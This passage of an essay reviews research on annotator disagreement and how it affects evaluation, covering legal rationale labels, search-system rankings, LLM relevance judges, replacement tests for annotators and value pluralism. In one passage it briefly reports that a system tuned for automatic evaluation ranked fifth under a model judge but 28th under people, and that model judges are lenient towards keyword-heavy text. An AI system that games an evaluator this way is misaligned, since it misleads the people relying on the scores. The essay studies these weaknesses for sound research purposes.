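A consistency test can't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating how "helpful" a response is, where one annotator may take the word to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, and they will seem to have different values when they are answering different questions. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists vague guidelines as a cause of disagreement, along with uncertain sentence meaning and annotators' behaviour.

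*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of this problem when annotators mark the reasons for their answers. It introduced a dataset called RAVE, for which two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, averaging 2,764 words per case. For each article of the human rights convention that the applicant said had been violated, the experts predicted whether the court would agree and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

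The two lawyers' kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. One lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373. Xu and colleagues expected few careless mistakes because both lawyers had helped write the guidelines and practised on ten other cases.

Xu and colleagues divided the possible causes of disagreement into two groups. In the first, the text may be ambiguous, badly written or missing necessary context. In the second, the annotators may make slips, differ in their opinions and backgrounds, or change over time, as the law does. The researchers then compared the lawyers' kappa on pairs with and without features that might indicate some of these causes.

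| Feature | Possible cause | Kappa without it | Kappa with it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official record omits the allegation | Missing context | 0.278 | 0.086 | 0.000008 |
| The allegation concerns Article 6, which has many parts | Missing context | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| The court's judges were split | Ambiguous law | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
| The court lists the case as a key case | Ambiguous law | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |

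Agreement also fell as the number of paragraphs in the facts increased (r = −0.27).

The drop from 0.278 to 0.086 may have come from how the allegations were presented to the lawyers. The court's database tends to record only the main allegations, so the ones it omitted were mostly secondary. The researchers found these in the judgments and added them to the list the lawyers saw. But the lawyers weren't told which allegations were the main ones, and they said this affected how they read a case. Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mainly from missing information about the legal context.

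Missing information may well have caused some of the disagreement, but not most of it. The averages imply that only about 15 of the 76 pairs involved an omitted allegation. If the lawyers had agreed as well on those as on the others, their overall kappa would have risen only from 0.24 to 0.28. Secondary allegations may also have less relevant text to find, which would make agreement harder even with full information. One lawyer found nothing to highlight for six pairs, and the other found nothing for three of those six.

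The lawyers agreed more on the cases that had divided the judges, which goes against the idea that ambiguous law caused the lawyers' disagreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had become settled by the time the lawyers read the cases, but they didn't test this.

The paper also reports that the lawyers agreed more on the reasons when they predicted different outcomes, which would be surprising. However, it defines the relevant variable as 1 when the predictions were the same, then discusses the result as if 1 meant they were different. Kappa is 0.341 when the variable is 1 and 0.225 when it is 0. Under the stated definition, the lawyers therefore agreed more on the reasons when they predicted the same outcome, as expected. The paper doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the result can't support either conclusion.

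The two lawyers agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.24, and six models from the BERT family agreed with them even less, at about 0.12 with one lawyer and just under 0.10 with the other. Giving the models the text of the relevant article made them better at predicting outcomes but hardly changed which words they relied on. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models are right for the wrong reasons. But because the lawyers agreed so little, a model could reason quite like one of them and still score low against the other.

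Unclear questions affect comparisons of chatbot responses too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes 20% and 22% of the disagreements in two datasets to requests that the two responses interpreted in different but valid ways. Differences in length played a part in 38% and 44%, and a disagreement could have several causes. The paper concludes that most disagreements come from people's preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. But this conclusion is based on reading the responses, and the paper's list of causes has no category for annotators' mistakes. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement, even if an annotator clicked the wrong button.

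### How much each cause explains

No study has measured all of these causes on the same items, so any estimate of each one's share is rough. For labels on disputed items, stable differences between people account for about a quarter of the disagreement, and perhaps a third in natural language inference.

Slips probably account for no more than another quarter of the disagreement. In VariErr, disagreement fell by about 23% once people had withdrawn the answers they no longer accepted. Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech gives a similar limit. People disagreed 26.1% of the time when they followed their own feelings and 6.3% when they had detailed guidelines. Guidelines don't stop people from misreading a post or clicking the wrong button, so if both groups were equally careless, slips can't have caused more than 6.3 of the 26.1 points. The limit would be somewhat higher if clear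 rules make people more careful, which they may.

That leaves about half of the disagreement, which comes from people who could have given either answer. Slips may make up a larger share on ordinary items, where people have less reason to be undecided.

Disagreement caused by an underspecified task can't be counted as a separate share of the total, because such a task can make one person answer inconsistently and lead another to settle on a private interpretation. Detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement in the hate speech experiment, but this may be partly because they told people to set aside their own standards. These estimates also apply only to labels. None of these studies had people mark the words in a text and then mark them again later under the same conditions, so there is no comparable estimate for people's reasons.

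### An experiment that would separate the causes

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) shows how part of such an experiment could work. Crowd workers rated how toxic comments were, or how similar two words were, by giving the range of scores they found acceptable. A wide range meant a worker was unsure, and ranges that didn't overlap meant workers disagreed. Some workers also saw context, such as the comment being replied to. Others got extra guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic," which an earlier group had written after discussing its disagreements.

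Context made people surer about the most ambiguous items but did not significantly reduce disagreement. Guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed items but did not make people significantly surer, and on the most disputed word pairs people became less sure of their ratings. This suggests that uncertainty and disagreement are partly separate problems. But the most ambiguous and most disputed groups contained only five items each, and the guidelines had no significant effect across all the items.

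A fuller experiment could randomly assign people to four groups, with or without context and with brief or detailed instructions. Everyone would label the same posts, mark the words that justified their labels and explain why. Two weeks later they would do it again. They would then look at both of their own answers and say which they still accepted, before seeing anyone else's. Finally, the people with brief instructions would read the detailed ones and say whether they had understood the question differently and whether they agreed with the rules.

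For annotator C, the results would point to different causes.

| What C does | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Marks other words the second time and rejects words 6 and 7 on review | A slip |
| Marks other words the second time but accepts both answers | Indecision |
| Marks words 6 and 7 both times, but drops them after learning what word 6 means | Missing knowledge |
| Marks words 6 and 7 both times, but had understood the question differently | An unclear task |
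| Marks words 6 and 7 both times and still thinks they are the reason, even if the rules say otherwise | A different standard |

With 20 people in each group and 100 posts, the experiment would need 16,000 judgments. If the answers varied as much as they did in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, the difference between how often people disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with others would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points in each group. The repeated marks would also make a model's score easier to interpret. If C's two sets of marks had an average token-F1 of 0.70, a model that scored 0.70 against C would match C's marks as closely as C's two sets match each other.

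## Whether disagreement changes which system looks better

A researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need to know why annotator C marked words 6 and 7. In the eight-word post, the choice of reference changed the winner. Model X won against the majority's words, Model Z against the spread of marks, and Model Y against the closest accepted reason. But researchers usually rank models on many posts. If C's marks help different models on different posts, the effects may cancel out over thousands of posts, and the ranking may stay the same whoever supplied the reference. Search researchers have studied this question the longest.

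### Ranking the same systems with a second assessor

The usual test keeps each system's search results fixed, scores them once with each assessor's judgments, and compares the two rankings. Kendall's tau measures how similar the rankings are. It looks at every pair of systems and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

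τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means 5% of the pairs are in opposite orders.

Ellen Voorhees did the best-known work of this kind, published in 1998 and 2000. According to Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, she ranked the systems submitted to TREC-6 twice, once with the official relevance judgments and once with an independent set. Agreement between the two sets of judgments was only 0.52 (kappa), but the correlation between the two rankings was 0.8956 (tau).

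Assessors with a kappa of 0.52 can still disagree a lot about which documents are relevant. If each assessor called a fifth of the documents relevant, they would agree on about 85% of all documents, but mostly because they rejected the same ones. They would both choose only about 45% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

Rankings can stay the same when assessors disagree because each assessor's labels are used to score every system. A strict assessor lowers all the scores but may barely change the gaps between them. Competing systems also often return the same disputed document, so its label raises or lowers their scores together. When only one system returns a disputed document, the label may help that system on one query and hurt it on another.

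### What averaging can't remove

The gap that researchers observe between two systems has roughly three parts:

observed gap = true gap + bias + noise

The true gap between two systems is the one that the correct labels would give, if you believe in a single right reference, or the one that a very large group of assessors would give, if you prefer the spread of judgments. Noise is the effect of particular assessors' quirks on particular queries. If those effects are independent across queries, the noise has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation for one query and n is the number of queries. Bias is a tendency to favour one system across all the queries, and it doesn't shrink as n grows.

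Suppose s is 0.2. The chance of putting the two systems in the wrong order is then as follows.

| True gap | Bias towards the worse system | Queries | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | 50 | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | None | 50 | 24% |
| 0.02 | None | 500 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 50 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 500 | Over 99.9% |

With 50 queries, disagreement between assessors rarely reverses a large gap between two systems, but it often reverses a small one. Adding queries fixes this if the assessors are unbiased. If they share a bias toward the worse system that is larger than the true gap, adding queries makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

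### Four legal experts and fifteen search systems

The rankings sometimes changed a great deal in *NormasTCU*, the collection assessed by four experts, all auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. The experts graded documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant to 46 queries. On 54% of the 812 query-document pairs, all the experts who gave a grade agreed, usually on "irrelevant". Their grades differed by one step on 28% of the pairs. On the other 18%, at least one expert chose "relevant" and another chose "irrelevant".

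Some of this disagreement came from ambiguous queries. One query was "rules of procedure", but both the court and its training institute have such rules. The experts had to decide for themselves what the searcher wanted, so one expert could reject the institute's documents and another accept them without either making a mistake.

The researchers ranked 15 search systems by each expert's judgments and compared each ranking with the one from the experts' average grades. They scored the systems on four measures. Precision is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten. nDCG gives more credit for higher grades and for results nearer the top, while MRR depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. The taus were as follows.

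| | Precision | Recall | nDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Expert 2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Expert 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Expert 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Voorhees regards rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent in practice, and sees noticeable differences below 0.8. By that standard, hiring only Expert 1 would have led a researcher to the same conclusions as hiring all four experts, but hiring only Expert 2 would not. The system with the best recall on the average grades fell to twelfth place under Expert 2's judgments and eighth under Expert 4's.

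Different opinions about relevance probably aren't the main reason the experts' rankings differ. Experts 2 and 4 left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, while the other two left 7 each, and search measures usually treat an unjudged document as irrelevant. Experts 1 and 2 agreed on the grades more than any other two experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.73. Yet on recall, Expert 1's ranking was the closest to the one based on the average, and Expert 2's was the furthest from it.

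The systems were also similar. Eight of the 15 were versions of one keyword-matching method, and all 15 had precision between 0.14 and 0.19. Each query had only about 6.5 relevant documents, so one changed label could noticeably alter a system's recall. The experts' taus are also somewhat inflated, because each expert's own grades contributed to the average.

### Making a ranking depend less on who took part

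Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *StableVal*, try to reduce the effect of changing the annotators. Their method begins like Dawid and Skene's, by estimating each annotator's error rates and the probability of each possible true label. But instead of keeping the most probable label, it gives each response partial credit:

credit = Σ P(level c) × v(c)

Here v(c) is the value of a quality level, such as 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. A system's score is its average credit.

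Suppose a response has a 0.55 probability of being correct. A hard label gives it full credit. If one annotator leaves and that probability drops to 0.45, the hard label changes to incorrect and the response loses all its credit. Under StableVal, its credit falls only from 0.55 to 0.45.

Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly ranked systems using random subsets of the annotators and measured how much each system's rank varied. The average standard deviations, in rank positions, were as follows.

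| | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | StableVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots' answers | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| Six systems' medical summaries | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

StableVal was steadier than majority voting on the chatbots but less steady on the medical summaries, where two annotators and 39 summaries provide little information about the annotators' error rates. Two other datasets each had only two systems, and the order of those systems never changed under any method.

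With all 65 annotators, StableVal and majority voting ranked the six chatbots in the same order, even though the annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses. One chatbot's score rose from 0.478 to 0.622, but it stayed in fourth place. On the medical summaries, however, five of the six systems changed places.

A ranking that stays the same whoever the annotators are can still be wrong. Ranking systems alphabetically, for example, would always give the same order. In simulations where the true scores were known, StableVal's scores had a higher mean squared error than majority voting's (0.0057 against 0.0048) when each item had three labels, which is about as many as most real datasets have. With five or more labels, StableVal's error was lower than majority voting's.

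StableVal makes the same assumptions as Dawid and Skene's method, so it can reduce noise but can't detect a bias that all the annotators share. It may also treat a minority's consistent judgments as unreliable, a danger that Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge.

### When a language model is the assessor

Shared bias is a greater concern when language models replace human assessors, because one model may judge every document. As with human assessors, the rankings of systems usually agree better than the labels on documents. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite earlier studies of TREC data in which rankings from human and model judgments had taus of 0.86 to 0.94, though the judgments themselves had kappas of at most about 0.5.

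The same thing happened in *NormasTCU*, which tested three models with two prompts each. The models agreed less with individual experts (kappas of 0.32 to 0.53) than the experts agreed with each other (0.55 to 0.73). But when systems were ranked by nDCG, the models' rankings had taus of 0.81 to 0.92 with the ranking from the average grades, well above the 0.54 of Experts 2 and 4. The models had the advantage of judging all 812 pairs.

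Models that judge relevance tend to err by accepting too many passages. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the highly capable models of 2024 agreed with TREC's assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies of other collections. But the assessors called 33% of the passages relevant, while most of the better models called more than half relevant. The passages that models wrongly accepted contained more of the query's words than those they correctly rejected.

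In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same leniency in four small open models. On a four-grade scale, the models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Their confidence scores were nearly as high when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right, so discarding low-confidence judgments wouldn't remove many of these errors.

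A judge that is lenient towards every passage doesn't necessarily change how the systems rank, since they all benefit. The ranking can change when the leniency helps some systems more than others. It could help systems more if they return passages full of the query's words or use a language model to rank their results.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether model judges favour rankings made by models. For each query, they used human labels to rank up to 100 passages perfectly, then made worse versions by swapping good passages with bad ones. They compared these with rankings by language models and by keyword search. Some of the nDCG scores for the 2019 queries are below.

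| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order by the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect order with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking scored 0.145 below the perfect ranking under the human judgments but 0.083 above it under Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments. Across all 14 rankings, tau between the human and model results was only 0.08 for the 2019 queries and 0.14 for the 2020 queries. The judge's scores for the perfect ranking hardly changed when the researchers had a model rewrite the passages, so machine-written prose didn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement.

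The perfect ranking was bound to win under the human labels, because those labels determined its order. A second human assessor would have disagreed with some of them, which might have shrunk the perfect ranking's lead. The experiment has no second set of human judgments, so we can't tell how much of the reversal is specific to model judges. Still, a reversal this large is a strong reason not to use a language model to judge whether language models rank documents better than other methods.

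Model judges also agree less with human judges when the systems are close in quality. Saha and colleagues report that when Clarke and Dietz (2025) considered only the 20 best systems, Kendall's tau between the human and model rankings fell to about 0.51, which means that about a quarter of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

A high tau for a whole competition can hide mistakes in ranking the best systems. Eighty systems form 3,160 pairs, but only 190 of those pairs are between two of the top 20. If a quarter of those 190 were in the wrong order and every other pair were right, the overall tau would still be 0.97. Balog and colleagues warn that including more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation, even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

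Two human assessors would probably also disagree more about the top 20 than about the whole field, so a tau of 0.51 doesn't measure how much worse a model is than a second person. Another result from Clarke and Dietz, which Balog and colleagues describe, is clearer evidence of bias. A system built to do well under automatic evaluation came fifth when a model judged the results, but 28th when people did.

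### Highlighted passages without a human comparison

A model can also judge a document correctly for the wrong reason. Saha and colleagues examined this with Wikipedia articles that assessors had highlighted, from the 2009 and 2010 collections of INEX, an evaluation programme. They gave models more than 10,000 documents that the assessors had judged relevant and measured how much of the text the models highlighted matched the assessors' highlights.

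The best F1 was 0.67, from GPT-4.1-mini on the 2009 collection. Its average recall was 0.81 and its average precision was 0.58, so it found most of the text the assessors had marked but also selected a lot they hadn't. This F1 was calculated from the two averages. Averaging the F1 scores of individual documents could not have given a higher figure and would probably have given a lower one.

A program that highlights everything can do just as well on some documents. If an assessor marked half of a document, the program's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An older model, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to do this. With one set of examples in its prompt, it highlighted more than half of the text in about 81% of the 2009 documents.

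We also need to know how well two assessors would match each other. Suppose one marks a 30-word sentence and another marks the 60-word paragraph that contains it. Their F1 is 2 × 30/(30 + 60), or 0.67, even though they may have found the same evidence. GPT-4.1-mini did as well as a second person if assessors typically match each other at 0.67, but much worse if they typically reach 0.90. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their results should be interpreted in light of agreement between assessors, but that little information about it exists for INEX.

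The missing comparison matters less for ranking the models, because both were scored against the same highlights. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher F1 than Llama 3.1 8B on both collections with every set of examples. The omission matters more for the study's conclusion that language models can't replace human assessors, which the highlighting scores alone don't establish. The judgments of whole documents give that conclusion some support, since GPT-4.1-mini rejected 39% of the documents in the 2009 collection that the assessors had called relevant.

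### Why agreement between people isn't a ceiling

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as the highest score a model could reach. In the eight-word post, A and B have a token-F1 of 0.67 with each other and 0 with C, so the three pairs average 0.22. All three models score higher than this, with Model Z averaging 0.60, Model X 0.53 and Model Y 0.33.

Model Y's advantage comes from an unfair comparison. Y displays the same words as C and gets credit for matching C, but C's own average is zero because it excludes C's comparison with itself.

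Model Z's advantage is real, and it comes from giving answers that fall in the middle of people's answers. For example, suppose people's ratings of an item vary independently around an average, with variance σ². The expected squared difference between two people's ratings is 2σ², because both vary. If a model always gives the average, the expected squared difference between its rating and a person's is only σ². The model agrees with people better than they agree with each other, although it may never give a rating that any of them would choose.

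The real ceiling is the best score that any single answer could get. For the eight-word post, that is an average token-F1 of 0.61, which a model would get by marking words 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Model Z's 0.60 therefore leaves almost no room to improve, even though it is far below a perfect score of 1. Agreement between people instead shows how well one more person would do. That score is easy to beat on this post, since the program that marks every word averages 0.50, more than twice the annotators' 0.22.

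### Testing a model against one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a fairer comparison between a model and a person. Their test asks whether a model could take an annotator's place:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that annotator's answer matches the other annotators' answers, and how well the model's answer does.
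2. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator (ρ_model), and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

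The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. Suppose that on 100 items, the model does better than an annotator on 25, worse on 20, and equally well on 55. Then ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.75. The model wins with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.01 before the correction) but not without one (p ≈ 0.23). The result therefore depends partly on the allowance, which is how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a cheaper annotator.

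Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. Since they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset, this doesn't mean that any particular model would usually pass.

One post is too few for a significance test, but the eight-word post can illustrate the first step of the procedure. The table shows the average token-F1 with the two annotators remaining after one is left out.

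| Left out | That annotator | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Program that marks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Every model does at least as well as the annotator it would replace, and so does the program that marks every word. Over many posts like this one, all of them could pass the test. The test can show that a model matches a group's annotations at least as well as a typical member does, but this is very easy when the members hardly agree.

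*AltRA-Test* addresses this by recommending its own version only when people's agreement, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2. A, B and C have an alpha of −0.08, well below that threshold. The new version also removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and several human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10% in a panel of the standard size. For example, if disagreement is 0.50 with only people, it may rise to 0.55, which lowers alpha from 0.50 to 0.45.

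Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed (47%). In many of these cases, replacing a person with the model increased agreement.

Higher agreement isn't always better, because a model can raise a panel's agreement by never taking the minority's side. If 70% of people always call a certain kind of post offensive and 30% never do, two people chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. A model that always calls these posts offensive disagrees with a random person only 30% of the time, so the average disagreement in a panel of two people and the model is 34%. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. For researchers who want to represent different perspectives, it recommends a separate test within each group.

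### A benchmark that reports the human score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how an estimate of human performance changes the meaning of a model's score. The benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and models choose between the two in each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The model is 40 points short of a perfect score but about 17 points behind humans, who would also miss about 23 points.

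The 60% score is also only 10 points above guessing. With just 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. A score of 60% is therefore weak evidence of any ability to judge proposals, especially when it is the highest of several models' scores.

Newer models didn't do better in a November rerun. Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below chance could easily be bad luck, but it could also mean that the model consistently prefers proposals the experts rejected. With more pairs, a gap caused by such a preference would become clearer instead of averaging out.

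## Whether disputes about values need a different standard from disputes about evidence

If a model keeps preferring research proposals that experts rejected, it may be wrong about which ones would work, or it may give some results more weight than the experts do. Running the proposed experiments could show which proposals work, but not how much each result matters. Disagreements about how much results matter may therefore need a different standard.

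### Wording, evidence and values

People can disagree about what a text says, how much a piece of evidence weighs, or which considerations ought to matter.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank, 2026) discusses a natural language inference item on which annotators disagreed about what a text says. The first sentence says that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second says that advances in electronics do. Of 100 annotators, 82 thought the second sentence followed from the first, 17 thought it neither followed nor conflicted, and one thought it contradicted the first. They disagreed because they had different ideas of how electronics relates to technology. The word "generally" may also have contributed, since a general rule can have exceptions. A guideline could settle both points, and probably nobody would object to either choice.

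A scenario from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, could lead to disputes about both evidence and values. A climbing team is close to a Himalayan summit, where it could collect data that might lead to medical treatments, but Alex, the most reliable climber, shows mild confusion and slow reactions. Team members could disagree about how likely Alex is to become seriously ill and about how much danger to Alex the research justifies. Records of other climbers with the same symptoms would help to resolve the first dispute but could not settle the second.

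A simple calculation separates the two questions. Suppose p is the probability that Alex becomes seriously ill, H is how bad that would be, and V is the value of the data. Someone who weighs the harm against the benefit will go on if V is greater than p × H, that is, if p is less than V/H. Three imaginary climbers might reason as follows.

| | Estimate of p | Harm compared with the value of the data | Highest acceptable p | Decision |
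|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5% | 10 times as great | 10% | Go on |
| Jonas | 20% | 10 times as great | 10% | Turn back |
| Karim | 5% | 50 times as great | 2% | Turn back |

If better records put the risk at 5%, Jonas would change his mind but Karim wouldn't. A reference that stores only their decisions misses this difference and records them as agreeing. The calculation also assumes that people can weigh a climber's health and a discovery on one scale. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that many philosophers who believe in several basic values deny this.

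Annotators A and C might read word 6 of the eight-word post differently, or disagree about whether words 2 and 3 show that the writer means harm. Or they might agree on all of that but disagree about whether an insult is enough to make a post offensive. Their marks could look the same in all three cases.

### Why a guideline can hide a dispute about values

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives "This picture is painted in oils" as an example of a claim that people can dispute while agreeing on what would settle it. Someone may object that the paint is tempera, but both sides know what oil paint is, and a test could decide between them. But two people who agree on every fact about the picture can still dispute the claim "This picture is a work of art" because they disagree about what makes something art.

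Gallie called concepts such as art, democracy and social justice essentially contested, meaning that people disagree about the core of the concept and not just about borderline cases. Each concept has several parts, which people weigh differently. Each side can defend its use of the word with respectable arguments that need not convince the others. The sides are still discussing the same thing, because they all take their idea of it from shared examples.

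Gallie's examples were all terms of praise, but later writers extended the idea to terms of disapproval, and "offensive" is a plausible candidate. Suppose a guideline tells D, who objects to slurs, and E, who objects to threats, to count only slurs. They will give the same labels, and their kappa may reach 1, but E will still think that threats are offensive. A guideline that electronics counts as technology leaves no such objection. Annotators following guidelines they disagree with may partly explain why detailed guidelines raised agreement so much in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech.

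The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a similar difference between a parent telling children to be fair and telling them to follow a particular theory of fairness. In the first case, the children have to work out what fairness requires, and the parent may later admit that one of the parent's own examples was unfair. In the second, the parent has already decided what fairness requires. Likewise, annotators told to "mark what makes the post offensive" have to use their own views of offence, while those told to "mark the slurs" apply someone else's.

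A lasting dispute is not necessarily about values. Ignorance or stubbornness can also keep a dispute going, and calling it "essentially contested" can become an excuse for not looking for a mistake. Gallie also worried that people who learn that no argument can win may stop trying to persuade their opponents and decide to silence them instead.

### An argument for more than one standard

Sorensen and colleagues cite the political philosopher John Rawls among the theorists who valued pluralism, the acceptance of competing values and perspectives. An argument in that tradition against imposing one standard can be set out in five steps:

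1. On some questions, informed and careful people disagree because they give different weight to the same considerations.
2. No evidence or argument that they all accept shows whose weights are right.
3. An evaluation with one reference treats every other answer as wrong, and developers who train models to do well on it will spread the answer it favours.
4. Nobody should impose an answer on people who have good reasons to reject it if there is a workable alternative.
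5. There is a workable alternative, because evaluators can use several references or judge the reasoning without requiring one conclusion.

An evaluation therefore shouldn't impose one standard on those questions, though it could still hold everyone to one standard on how likely Alex is to become ill.

The first premise is true of Ines and Karim, but it covers only part of the disagreement in annotated data. Stable differences between people account for perhaps a quarter of the disagreement on disputed labels, and some of those differences concern wording or habit. The second premise is hard to establish because a convincing argument may not have appeared yet. The third depends on how people use the score. A benchmark imposes very little if only a few researchers read it, but it could affect millions of people if developers use it to train a popular chatbot.

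The fourth premise is a claim about values. Someone who believes that there are moral truths, and that a benchmark has got them right, may see nothing wrong with imposing them. A pluralist can ask how that person would feel if an opponent wrote the benchmark. That possibility is a good reason to share control of the reference, but it doesn't show that the person's moral beliefs are false. The fifth premise fails when people have to act together, because the team can't both go on and turn back.

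Some of Sorensen and colleagues' other reasons for pluralism don't depend on the fourth premise. Users want to adapt models to their own needs, and exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. If many institutions use similar systems, they may all make the same unfair decision about the same people. But these reasons are practical, and someone who accepts only them could drop pluralism wherever it stopped providing these benefits.

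Xu and colleagues describe how researchers first treated variation in labels as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve models. They argue that researchers should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it expresses the diversity of human values. This would give researchers a reason to keep disagreement even if it made a model slightly less accurate, when someone who valued it only as a signal would discard it.

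Their practical proposals concern the data developers use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer. They want developers to choose annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents, publish each annotator's responses, and collect ratings and written comments as well as choices between two answers. When an institution needs one decision, they recommend that it follow the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions with it. The expedition could likewise turn back and record why Ines disagreed.

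The case for intrinsic value is weaker than the case for these practices. Xu and colleagues use the question of whether electronics counts as technology as an example of the variation they want to preserve, yet a person's answer to it tells us little about their values. If variation deserves protection because it expresses values, that reason applies much more strongly to Ines and Karim than to the 17 annotators who chose "neutral". Preserving all the variation would also preserve some mistakes, which Xu and colleagues don't want.

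### Three aims for a model

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, each with its own test. They name the first after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable.

| Aim | What the model should do | What it would do for the expedition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present all the reasonable answers | Explain the case for going on and the case for turning back | Someone has to decide what is reasonable |
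| Steerable pluralism | Answer faithfully from a given view | Answer as a utilitarian would when asked to | Someone has to decide which views to allow, and the model may produce stereotypes |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a population does | Recommend turning back 70% of the time if 70% of people would | Someone has to choose the population, and common but harmful views will appear often |

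For Overton pluralism, they define a correct answer as one that people can verify conclusively, or that an overwhelming majority from different backgrounds accept. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population, and developers can add restrictions, for example for safety. For a question x, the window is

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

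and the model should present everything in W(x). This definition lets popularity make an answer reasonable, which is more defensible for values than for facts. The belief that price cuts of 20% and 30% make 50% shouldn't qualify, however many people share it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest that models state how much support each answer has.

In the eight-word post, Model Z comes closest to Overton pluralism because it shows words from both the reason A and B share and C's reason. Model Y did best against the closest accepted reason, but it leaves out the reason two of the three annotators gave. None of the three models is steerable, because each gives one fixed answer. A distributional model would give each annotator's reason a third of the time, so most users would see only one of them. A developer therefore can't always pursue all three aims at once.

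Training on human preferences may also move a model away from the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions or match people's preferences. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers to survey and personality questions were further from people's answers after the training. For a Llama 2 model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models are now obsolete and the tests were multiple-choice, so the effect may not be the same size in current chatbots.

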